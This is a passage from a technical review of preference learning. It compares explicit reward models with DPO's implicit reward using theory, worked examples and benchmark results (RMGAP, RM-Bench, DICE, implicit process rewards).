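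Im and Li also find that no margin on a training pair exceeds $\log 3$ at the end of the training period they study. The model therefore still misranks any pair in which the reference model favored the rejected response by a factor of more than $3^{1/\beta}$, or about 59,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

### The agree/disagree test

Razin and colleagues first tested their prediction on a small set of responses. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The four chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the four rejected responses expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

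| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit reward generalized perfectly to new prompts, as Im and Li's theorem suggests, but ranked almost every paraphrased pair in the wrong order. Its accuracy on those pairs was far below the 50% in the theorem about unfamiliar tokens, so it must have learned something that favored the wrong responses.

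The opening words of the paraphrases probably contributed to the near-zero accuracy. Two of the four rejected responses in training began with "My", and no chosen response did, so training lowered the probability of starting a response with that word. Both paraphrases that express agreement start with "My", while those that express disagreement start with "I", which opened none of the training responses. This is a clear case of reliance on a particular token, but the coincidence may explain much of the result. With only two paraphrases on each side, the test shows that a complete reversal can happen but provides little evidence of how common it is.

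### Tests on six language models

The main experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested them on 200 held-out pairs. To create a token-level shift, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the held-out responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. For a domain shift, they used mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench and mathematics pairs from RewardMATH.

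They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracies over the six models and three random seeds.

| Test data | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
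| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on the held-out pairs (75.2% vs. 64.6%) and under token-level shift (66.5% vs. 60.2% on average). Under domain shift, the implicit reward was more accurate (72.0% vs. 62.1%). The explicit reward was more accurate in all 18 comparisons on the original and paraphrased pairs, counting each model and seed separately.

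These results support the prediction that an explicit reward ranks reworded responses more accurately than an implicit reward does. They are weaker evidence that rewording lowers the implicit reward's accuracy more. Averaged over the three altered test sets, the explicit reward lost 8.7 points of accuracy and the implicit reward lost 4.4. The explicit reward lost about 35% of its advantage over guessing, and the implicit reward lost about 30%.

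Paraphrasing removed almost half of the implicit reward's advantage over guessing, compared with a quarter of the explicit reward's, as the theory predicts. But translation, which replaced nearly every word, lowered the implicit reward's accuracy by only about 3 points. The implicit reward must therefore have used some cues that survive translation, perhaps length, layout or numbers.

Most of the explicit reward's advantage was already present on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, because new responses from the same source resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish it from other reasons an implicit reward might learn less from 2,000 pairs.

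The largest difference between the two rewards in the study appeared after training on RewardMATH. Both ranked about 97% of the held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit reward reached 98.8% and the implicit reward only 51.5%. The paper classifies this as a token-level shift because both datasets contain mathematics, although the shift is broader than paraphrasing because the problems and solutions also differ. The implicit reward was more accurate on the RewardBench pairs after training on general chat, at 73.7%. Training on RewardMATH apparently taught it cues that worked only within that dataset.

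The advantage of the implicit reward under domain shift is also uneven. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 22 points higher than the explicit reward on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 8 points higher on code, but the two scored the same on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward scored 14 points higher on code, but neither reward did better than guessing on chat. Reliance on tokens explains why an explicit reward might have no advantage in a new domain, but not why an implicit reward should do better there. Razin and colleagues leave this question open.

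They also measured the difference in reward between the two responses in a pair, relative to the overall spread of rewards. On average, this difference was larger for the explicit reward in every category. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, for example, it was 1.01 standard deviations, against 0.81 for the implicit reward. Earlier theoretical work by some of the same researchers found that small differences in reward slow reinforcement learning, so the larger difference may be another advantage of explicit models.

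### Other differences between the two rewards

An explicit reward uses only the representation of the complete response, whereas an implicit reward also depends on the representations of partial responses, which could be misleading. Razin and colleagues tested this possibility with an explicit reward model that averages the representations at every token of the response. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference model to test whether subtracting the reference log-probability was the problem.

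Neither change removed the pattern. Both explicit versions were more accurate than both implicit versions under token-level shift, while the implicit versions were comparable or better under domain shift. This test used only Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. Swamy and colleagues found something similar with Pythia. Dropping the reference model improved accuracy on held-out pairs, but an explicit model was still more accurate.

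A third kind of reward model prompts the language model to say whether a response is good and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. Like an implicit reward, it relies on token probabilities, but not those of the tokens in the response. After training on UltraFeedback, it ranked 71.4% of the held-out pairs correctly and 66.6% under token-level shift, much closer to the standard explicit model than to the implicit reward. After training on RewardMATH, it reached 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general.

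### Why Lin and colleagues found a different pattern

Lin and colleagues found the explicit and implicit rewards about equally accurate on pairs from the training source, while Razin and colleagues found a difference of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. On other datasets, Lin and colleagues found a small advantage for the explicit reward, and Razin and colleagues found a large advantage for the implicit reward.

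The two studies disagree about other datasets mostly because they chose different ones. Lin and colleagues tested mainly on chat and summaries rather than mathematics or code. Switching to a new chat dataset changes more than the wording, but it is still closer to a token-level shift than switching from chat to code is. On data with this kind of shift, the explicit reward does better in both studies. The result depends on whether the words or the subject changed, so averaging over all unfamiliar data would hide the difference.

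The disagreement about familiar data is harder to explain, but one likely reason is the amount of training data. Razin and colleagues used 2,000 of the roughly 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, and Lin and colleagues probably used far more. On UltraFeedback, the explicit reward in the six-model experiment was only about 2 points less accurate than in Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2B, their smallest model, while the implicit reward was about 10 points less accurate. A reward that relies on particular words should need more examples, because more training responses cover more of the words and phrases in the test. The models and test pairs also differ between the studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

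The training settings may also matter. Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately and trained for only one or two epochs, while Razin and colleagues trained both methods for five epochs with the same learning rate, after which each ranked more than 99% of its training pairs correctly. This equalizes the fit to the training data, but it could hurt the implicit reward more if the later epochs mostly memorize particular phrases. When the researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with other learning rates and values of $\beta$, the six-model results held up, but those checks did not vary the number of pairs.

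Small training sets probably don't fully explain the gap between the two rewards, because Swamy and colleagues also found the explicit reward more accurate on familiar data when they used a large set of human comparisons of summaries. Both rewards could be trained on increasing shares of UltraFeedback and tested on the same paraphrased pairs each time. This would show whether more data closes the gap or only makes unfamiliar wording rarer in the test set.

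## Preferences that the implicit reward cannot represent

More preference data reduces errors from a small sample, but it does not help when the language model is too restricted to express the right reward or when no scalar reward fits people's preferences.

### A restricted policy class

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over responses. A real model can represent only the distributions its parameters allow, called its policy class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, under this restriction, DPO can make a model worse, even with unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

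Their example has no prompt and three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Response 2 is therefore the best and response 3 the worst. The model has a single parameter, $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big)$$

Training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three responses are equally probable and the average reward is 1. Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more probable and response 2 less probable. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Response 3's implicit reward is always halfway between the other two, so no value of $\theta$ puts the responses in the right order.

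Each pair pulls $\theta$ towards a different value. The true rewards of responses 1 and 3 differ by 1, which calls for $\beta\theta=1$. Responses 2 and 3 call for $\beta\theta=-2$, and responses 1 and 2 for $\beta\theta=-0.5$. DPO settles on a compromise that depends on how often the dataset compares each pair:

| Comparisons of 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | $\theta$ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward |
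|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |

The published figures match $\beta=1$, although the paper does not state the value. A larger $\beta$ would make the change in $\theta$ smaller but not alter its direction.

DPO makes the best response the most probable when the counts are equal, but the least probable when 50 of the 60 comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. If the other two counts are equal, the average reward starts to fall once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 are about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. The calculation uses the true preference probabilities, so multiplying every count by a thousand would not change the results.

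Neither ranking accuracy nor implicit reward accuracy on the dataset would reveal the failure. The harmed model ranks only one of the three pairs correctly, but that pair makes up 83% of the comparisons. The two accuracies are equal here because the reference model gives every response the same probability.

Equal counts do not always help either. If training starts at $\theta=2$, where response 1 already has 87% of the probability, equal counts lower the average reward from 0.90 to 0.87. Most of the probability that response 1 loses goes to response 3.

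### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues explain these results geometrically. The true rewards of the three responses are a point in three-dimensional space, while the implicit rewards that the model can express form a line. DPO projects the point onto the line by choosing the implicit reward that minimizes

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}\big]$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that raters prefer $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. If some point on the line reproduces the true preferences, the sum is zero there whatever the counts are. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors add the most to the sum. For a language model, the line becomes a curved surface with at most one dimension per parameter, in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response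 pair.

An explicit reward model that scores each response independently would recover the true reward differences from either dataset. RLHF with this reward model could not lower the average reward, even with the same one-parameter language model. Staying at the reference model incurs no KL penalty, so any other solution must raise the average reward by at least as much as its KL penalty.

### AuxDPO

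The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, uses the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same model. When $\beta$ is large, the RLHF solution stays close to the reference model, and its parameters are approximately

$$\theta^*\approx\theta_0+\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ are the reference model's parameters and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's distribution responds to each change of parameters. The expectation is over responses from the reference model. Adding a quantity $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward leaves the solution unchanged if $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}]=0$.

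AuxDPO therefore gives every response in the dataset its own trainable auxiliary variable $\delta$, adds $\delta_w-\delta_l$ to the DPO margin, and penalizes violations of this condition. These variables can then account for the part of the reward that the language model cannot represent. AuxDPO discards them after training.

In the example, the gradients for the three responses are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition is that responses 1 and 2 have the same $\delta$. The true rewards then split into two parts:

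$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

The model can represent the first part with $\beta\theta=-0.5$, and the auxiliary variables supply the second. The fit is exact, so the counts no longer affect the solution. AuxDPO reaches $\theta=-0.5$ and an average reward of 1.20 with either set of counts.

This is the RLHF solution only in the large-$\beta$ approximation. At $\beta=1$, maximizing the exact RLHF objective gives $\theta\approx-1.0$ and an average reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction but only half as far as the exact solution does. Developers often use a $\beta$ of 0.1 or less, where the approximation should be worse.

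Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models. They used RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions that they turned into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. They measured ranking accuracy by counting a pair as correct if the trained model itself favored the chosen response. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the model before training, first for DPO and then for AuxDPO.

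| Model | Test | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1%, 63.3% | 8.2%, 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0%, 66.7% | 14.3%, 32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6%, 45.8% | 6.3%, 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2%, 86.4% | 14.1%, 43.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1%, 61.8% | 11.3%, 22.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1%, 65.3% | −8.2%, 18.4% |

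AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, and it beat IPO and DPOP in all but one. DPOP is a DPO variant that discourages lowering the probability of the chosen response.

In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B generated answers to the MMLU-Pro questions. Training on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in several subjects, including history and law, whereas AuxDPO raised it in all ten subjects the paper lists.

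These large gains may not come from correcting a restricted policy class. Llama 3.1 8B has far more parameters (8 billion) than the experiment's version of UltraFeedback has pairs (about 340,000), so the gradients for different responses are plausibly linearly independent. If they are, only $\delta=0$ satisfies the condition on the training sample, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation avoids this by enforcing the condition loosely within each batch and adding a small bonus for nonzero values. The auxiliary variables may therefore work partly as an adjustable margin for each pair.

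Linear independence would also mean that, close to the reference model, DPO could fit any rewards on the training responses. The implicit rewards that Razin and colleagues trained did rank over 99% of their training pairs correctly. A restricted policy class is more likely to be a problem when training updates few parameters. Gopalan and colleagues report that, as their theory predicts, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter.

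### Preferences that fit no scalar reward

A larger model cannot help if the preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one.

Wills and colleagues measure such violations with the curl of the log-odds around a triangle of responses. If $f(y,y')$ is the log-odds that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, then

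$$\text{curl}=f(A,B)+f(B,C)+f(C,A)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds is the difference between two rewards. The log-odds around a cycle therefore sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. In the 70% cycle, each of the three terms is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ and the sum is about 2.54. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl, and they average its square over random triangles to get the triangle-curl. They prove that the triangle-curl is zero if and only if some scalar reward reproduces the preferences exactly.

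If the three pairs in the cycle are equally common, a predictor that takes both responses as input could reach 70% accuracy. A scalar reward must put the responses in a single order, which can agree with the majority preference on at most two of the three pairs. Its accuracy is therefore at most (70% + 70% + 30%)/3, or 56.7%. The same limit applies to ranking accuracy, because the model's probabilities also put the responses in a single order.

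By symmetry, DPO's loss is lowest when all three implicit rewards are equal, not when they follow the best of these orders. Equal rewards count as 50% accuracy and give a loss of 0.693, compared with 0.611 for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. For this excess loss of 0.082, the earlier inequality between loss and implicit reward accuracy allows an accuracy shortfall of up to $\sqrt{2\times0.082}\approx0.41$, or 41 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 20 points, so the bound holds but is loose here.

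Preferences can also have a nonzero curl without a cycle. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C, the curl is 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two preferences would require 84% of raters to prefer A to C. The best-fitting rewards predict 64%, 64% and 76% for the three pairs. These probabilities are wrong, but the order is right, so accuracy still reaches its maximum of 70%. A high triangle-curl therefore means a higher loss but not necessarily a lower accuracy.

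For any class of scores $\mathcal{S}$, Wills and colleagues bound the lowest excess loss that training could reach:

$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}L(s)-L^*\;\le\;\frac{1}{8}\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{curl}^2\big]$$

Here $\Delta_s$ is the difference between the scores of two responses, and $s^*$ is the score that best approximates the true log-odds. The first term shrinks as the model becomes more flexible, while the second depends only on the preferences. If the true and predicted probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, the paper also proves a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so a larger model cannot remove this part of the loss.

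The bound is fairly tight for the 70% cycle. In the theorem, responses are drawn independently, so some pairs contain the same response twice. With those pairs included, the excess loss is 0.055 and the upper bound is 0.060.

Training on a finite sample adds a further error, which shrinks with more data but can grow with the size of the network. Combining all the error terms with the inequality between loss and accuracy gives a guarantee for implicit reward accuracy. The detailed version of this guarantee covers networks that output a score directly, and the score then defines a language model by reweighting the reference model. An ordinary language model has to express that score through its token probabilities, so the rates may not apply to it.

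An explicit reward model also gives each response one scalar score, so cycles limit it in the same way. Cycles therefore cannot explain why explicit reward models often rank new pairs more accurately than implicit ones. Wills and colleagues note that the criterion also applies to other methods based on score differences, including IPO and SimPO.

It is unclear how much triangle-curl real preferences have. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves estimating this from data to future work. Datasets that compare each response with only one other contain no triangles, so they cannot show directly whether preferences are cyclic.

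### When RLHF or DPO has the advantage

Restricting the class of models does not always favor RLHF over DPO, because the explicit reward model can be restricted too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares the two methods, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It first considers the case of unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judges each trained model by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

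| What the models cannot represent | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| The language model cannot represent the optimum | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| The reward model cannot represent the true reward | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Both fall short, and can express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO are equally good, but online DPO can beat both |
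| Both fall short, and one can express more rewards | Either can be better |

The three-response example belongs to the second row. Shi and colleagues had constructed another case in which DPO leaves the model at its starting point, and Gopalan and colleagues show that the model can end up worse than it started. Online DPO does not necessarily close the gap in the second row, even with a sampling method designed to bring its loss closer to the RLHF objective.

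Shi and colleagues argue that the language model is more likely than a reward model of the same size to fail to represent the preferences because, as Swamy and colleagues also pointed out, the probability it gives each token must reflect the rewards of every possible continuation. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is a particular word, and 0 otherwise. The reference model writes that word half the time after first token A, but only 1% of the time after first token B. At $\beta=1$, the optimal model's odds of choosing A over B are about 1.8 times the reference model's, although the reward does not depend on the first token. To learn these odds, DPO must in effect learn how the reference model continues after each possible first token.

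The same argument leads to their result about finite data. They construct a task with two-token responses and $d$ features per token, where only $k$ of the features of the first token affect the reward. An explicit reward model can exploit this sparsity. The optimal language model generally cannot, because the value of the possible second tokens also affects the first choice and can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, and leaving out constants, the squared errors in the estimated reward differences are:

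| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Explicit reward, with a strict limit on the number of nonzero weights | $k\log d/n$ |
| Explicit reward, with a penalty on the size of the weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO | $d/n$ |

With $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and a million pairs, these expressions are about 0.00007, 0.008 and 0.001. Only the first guarantee beats DPO, and it requires a strict limit on nonzero weights, which generally takes a lot of computation to enforce. The proof that DPO cannot do better than $d/n$ requires $n$ to be at least roughly $d^2$, and with that much data the guarantee for the penalty, which is easier to compute, is always weaker than DPO's. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither the limit nor the penalty.

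The advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model with frozen features can work well using 4.2% to 7.5% of those features. For a model with 4,096 features, of which 5% matter, $d$ is only 2.4 times $k\log d$.

The proof also relies on an unusual language model, which gives each combination of preceding text and next token its own feature vector and learns separate weights for each position. The explicit reward uses the same features. A standard language model, which Razin and colleagues analyze, instead has a matrix with one vector per token, shared across positions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this difference. When they instead use one linear score for the whole response, the two methods need the same amount of data, so the result depends on the choice of form.

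Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they restricted the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. Online DPO did better when they instead restricted the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. These results fit the theory, but the experiments did not test ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

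A separate experiment trained implicit and explicit rewards on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward did better than the implicit one at judging both which response was safer and which was better overall. This supports the suggestion that Razin and colleagues found a larger gap on familiar data than Lin and colleagues did because they used fewer pairs. The result does not show that sparsity is the reason, since an implicit reward that relies on particular tokens would also need more examples. Neither sparsity nor reliance on tokens explains the implicit reward's advantage on mathematics and code.

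## The implicit reward as a scorer in benchmarks and in training

Developers use implicit rewards to compare finished responses, to label new preference pairs and to score individual steps of a solution. On a recent public benchmark, implicit rewards did much worse than the best explicit reward models, but the models also differed in other ways. In a benchmark comparison with matched training data, implicit rewards did better than explicit ones.

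### RMGAP and RewardBench

*RMGAP*, released in May 2026, tests whether a reward model can adjust to the kind of answer a prompt asks for. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in style, such as in formality, length and technical detail. Language models wrote the responses, then wrote a prompt for each one that was meant to make it the best of the four. In one item, one prompt asks for a precise definition of armed robbery for legal documents, and another asks for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention. Each prompt has two paraphrases.

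The table shows how often five of the 24 tested models ranked a pair correctly and how often they put the right response first among all four.

| Model | Reward | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
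| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

Random guessing would score 50% and 25%. So would a model that ignored the prompt, because each response is right for one of the four prompts and wrong for the other three. To do better, a model has to change its ranking when the prompt changes. Tulu-3-8B-DPO's pairwise accuracy means that it correctly reversed about 11% of pairs, net of reversals in the wrong direction, compared with 40% for the Skywork model.

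The 15-point difference in pairwise accuracy between these two models cannot be attributed to the form of the reward, because they also have different base models and training pairs. Skywork's developers concentrated on collecting and filtering preference data at a large scale. Tulu-3-8B-RM is a closer match for Tulu-3-8B-DPO because both use a Llama 3.1 8B base, and the gap between them is 7 points. *RMGAP* takes this as direct evidence for explicit reward models but does not establish that the two Tulu models were trained on the same pairs. The two also have different purposes. A DPO release has to write well, so its developers have little reason to choose training settings that make it a good scorer. An explicit reward does not guarantee accuracy either, since RM-Mistral-7B scored no better than chance.

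Both DPO models were fairly stable when only the wording of the prompt changed. They ranked the four responses in the same order across all three versions of a prompt 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. This is consistent with the theory that implicit rewards carry over to new prompts more easily than to new responses. But a model whose scores depend little on the prompt would also be stable, and the low accuracies suggest that this partly explains the stability.

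*RewardBench* (2024) earlier ranked explicit reward models and DPO models on one leaderboard, using pairs that cover chat, reasoning and safety. Its rankings have the same problem as the *RMGAP* scores, because the models differ in training data. Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues also used RewardBench pairs, but in controlled experiments, and found that whether explicit or implicit rewards did better depended on the training and test data. Gopalan and colleagues report ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, the benchmark's successor, so their results do not add evidence about implicit rewards.

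### Matched training data on RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of reward after training on the same datasets. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both a correct response and a subtly wrong one. Each response has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three, the correct response has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong response does in the other three.

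The comparison used models from the Tulu 2.5 series, whose developers had trained both an explicit reward model and a DPO model on each of four preference datasets. The reference model for DPO was Tulu 2 13B.

| Training data | Explicit reward | DPO with reference model | DPO without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
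| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward was more accurate in all four cases, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. The smaller leads may be within sampling error, and all the models come from one family, but its consistent lead is evidence against a general rule that explicit rewards are better.

The result may differ from Lin and colleagues' findings on chat and summaries because the test data differ. Mathematics and code make up half of the RM-Bench average, and implicit rewards trained on chat have previously done comparatively well in both. Liu and colleagues report only averages over the four areas for these models, so it is unclear whether the lead comes from mathematics and code.

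The small differences between responses in RM-Bench may also favor an implicit reward, which is sensitive to exact wording, though nobody appears to have tested this. In one example, the correct response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one is identical except that it has "entanglement" instead of "superposition". An explicit reward model gave them nearly equal scores, 4.48 and 4.47.

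The last column of the table gives accuracy without the reference model. The score is then the trained model's log-probability of the response, so this is ranking accuracy. It averages 50%, while the same models average 60% on implicit reward accuracy. Length alone does not explain the low scores. A preference for short responses helps in the three comparisons where the wrong response is more elaborate and hurts in the three where the correct response is more elaborate, so it pulls the average towards 50% instead of far below it.

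Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model is also the reason the implicit reward beats the explicit one. The drop in the last column shows that an implicit reward needs its reference model on this benchmark, but it does not explain the lead over explicit reward models, which do not use a reference model.

### Labeling a model's own responses

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* argues for using implicit rewards to label new training data. Its method, DICE, is a form of the iterative DPO that Lin and colleagues tested. DICE uses 16 responses to each prompt and labels them with the model's own implicit reward. It mixes the new pairs with pairs from the original dataset and uses the model from the start of each round as the new reference model.

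Before picking the best and worst responses, DICE subtracts a constant $\alpha$ times the response's length in characters from each implicit reward. The researchers choose $\alpha$ so that chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length. Without this penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for DICE and two alternatives. In one, the model also labels its own responses, but does so by writing out a grade from 0 to 5. The other continues DPO on the original pairs.

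| Starting model | Source of training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Written grades | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original pairs | 12.7% | 13.4% | 5.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B DPO | DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B DPO | Written grades | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
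| Llama 3 8B DPO | Original pairs | 18.2% | 20.2% | 21.0% | – |

DICE raised the win rate by 8 to 9 points over two rounds with no new outside judgments. The researchers tuned some settings on AlpacaEval 2 itself, but the models also improved on Arena-Hard, from 10.2% to 18.5% for Zephyr and from 22.3% to 39.1% for Llama. Fresh responses cannot explain the whole gain, because the version with written grades also used them but improved much less.

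Nearly all of the benefit depended on the length penalty. When Zephyr trained for one round on its own responses alone, its win rate was 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it, only 0.6 points above its starting rate. Lin and colleagues, who did not correct for length, found a similarly small gain from implicit labels. Most of the gains also disappeared in the third round. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed.

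They also compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model initialized from the same model and trained on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time and the explicit reward 62.4%. Another explicit reward model, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed 65.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that an implicit reward has an advantage when scoring responses from its own model.

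The selection of test pairs weakens this conclusion. The 500 pairs came from DICE's first-round dataset, where each pair consists of the responses that DICE's length-adjusted implicit reward scores highest and lowest. The test therefore consisted largely of pairs whose two responses received very different implicit rewards. Most scorers are more accurate on pairs they score far apart than on random ones, and the test pairs were not selected by the explicit models' scores. A fair test would use random pairs of responses, or select pairs with each reward in turn.

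Two other studies found no such advantage. Tang and colleagues' models were not clearly better than chance at ranking their own responses, and Zhang, Zhou and Cai found explicit reward models more accurate on newly generated text. An implicit reward is therefore not always the better scorer, even on fresh samples from its own model. DICE's experiments also did not include a model trained on labels from the matched explicit reward, so they show that implicit labels can help, but not that they help more than explicit ones.

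### Scoring individual reasoning steps

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can score an unfinished response. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this to build a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final result. Training such a model normally requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd, a common automatic method, gets these labels by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations.

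Yuan and colleagues trained only on whether complete solutions were correct. They then defined the value of the first $k$ tokens as the implicit reward collected so far:

$$q_k=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

The reward of a step is the change in $q$ from its beginning to its end. To justify this, they prove that $q_k$ is a kind of average of the final implicit reward $r$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. Since $e^{r/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response, it splits into a part for the first $k$ tokens and a part for the rest:

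$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le k}\big]=e^{q_k/\beta}\sum_{\text{continuations}}\pi_\theta(\text{continuation}\mid x,y_{\le k})=e^{q_k/\beta}$$

The reference model's probabilities for the continuations cancel, and the trained model's probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $q_k=\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$.

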